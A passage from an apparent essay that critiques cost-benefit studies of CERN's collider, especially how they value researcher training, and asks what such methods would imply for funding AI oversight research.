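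A later study supports the figure less than it appears to. Catalano, Giffoni and Morretta, in *Human and social capital accumulation within Research Infrastructures*, surveyed CERN's alumni network under a collaboration agreement with CERN that also funded the work. Only 15% answered, and 34% of those who compared their pay with that of similar people saw no difference. The study reports a premium of 5% to 11%, but the calculation behind it is doubtful. Each extra month at CERN was associated with a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the probability that someone expected to end their career earning over €60,000. Catalano and colleagues multiply this by an average stay of 44 months and present the result as an 11% rise in pay, when it is an 11-point rise in the probability of naming the top pay band. They also asked 322 supervisors, many of whom knew students who had never been to CERN, and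 85% thought the earlier estimate of 5% to 12% was reasonable or too low. This is better evidence than the students' own guesses, but the supervisors were reacting to a figure they had been given, and they too have a stake in CERN.

Florio and colleagues' treatment of senior researchers would cause more trouble if applied to oversight research. They assume that a scientific paper is worth at least what it cost to produce, so they cancel the scientists' salaries against the value of their publications and leave both out. This may be a reasonable shortcut in physics. For an oversight project whose findings nobody used, it would ignore the cost of supervision and assume the answer to the main question.

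A positive total also doesn't show that the collider was the best use of the money. Forte, the physicist among the three, says in Symmetry's *The value of basic research* that a defender of the spending has to say what the money would otherwise have bought, and why that would have been worth less. Later analyses of this kind also favoured building. Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues (2022), in *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a big science center*, estimated a 94% chance that the collider's upgrade would have a positive value. For the proposed successor, *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) reports that measurable benefits would exceed costs by 35%. Hossenfelder's objection applies to all these results, because a different large experiment might have trained the same students just as well.

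The collider analysis by Florio and colleagues still has an advantage over anything published about oversight because it estimates the value of training and compares it with the costs. A reader can therefore work out how small the training benefit would have to be for the project's costs to exceed its benefits. An oversight funder could do the same, but would need a measure other than salaries. In the collider analysis, a student who leaves physics for a better-paid job in finance adds to the benefits. By that measure, an oversight project would look best if the people it trained left safety for better-paid work on making AI more powerful.
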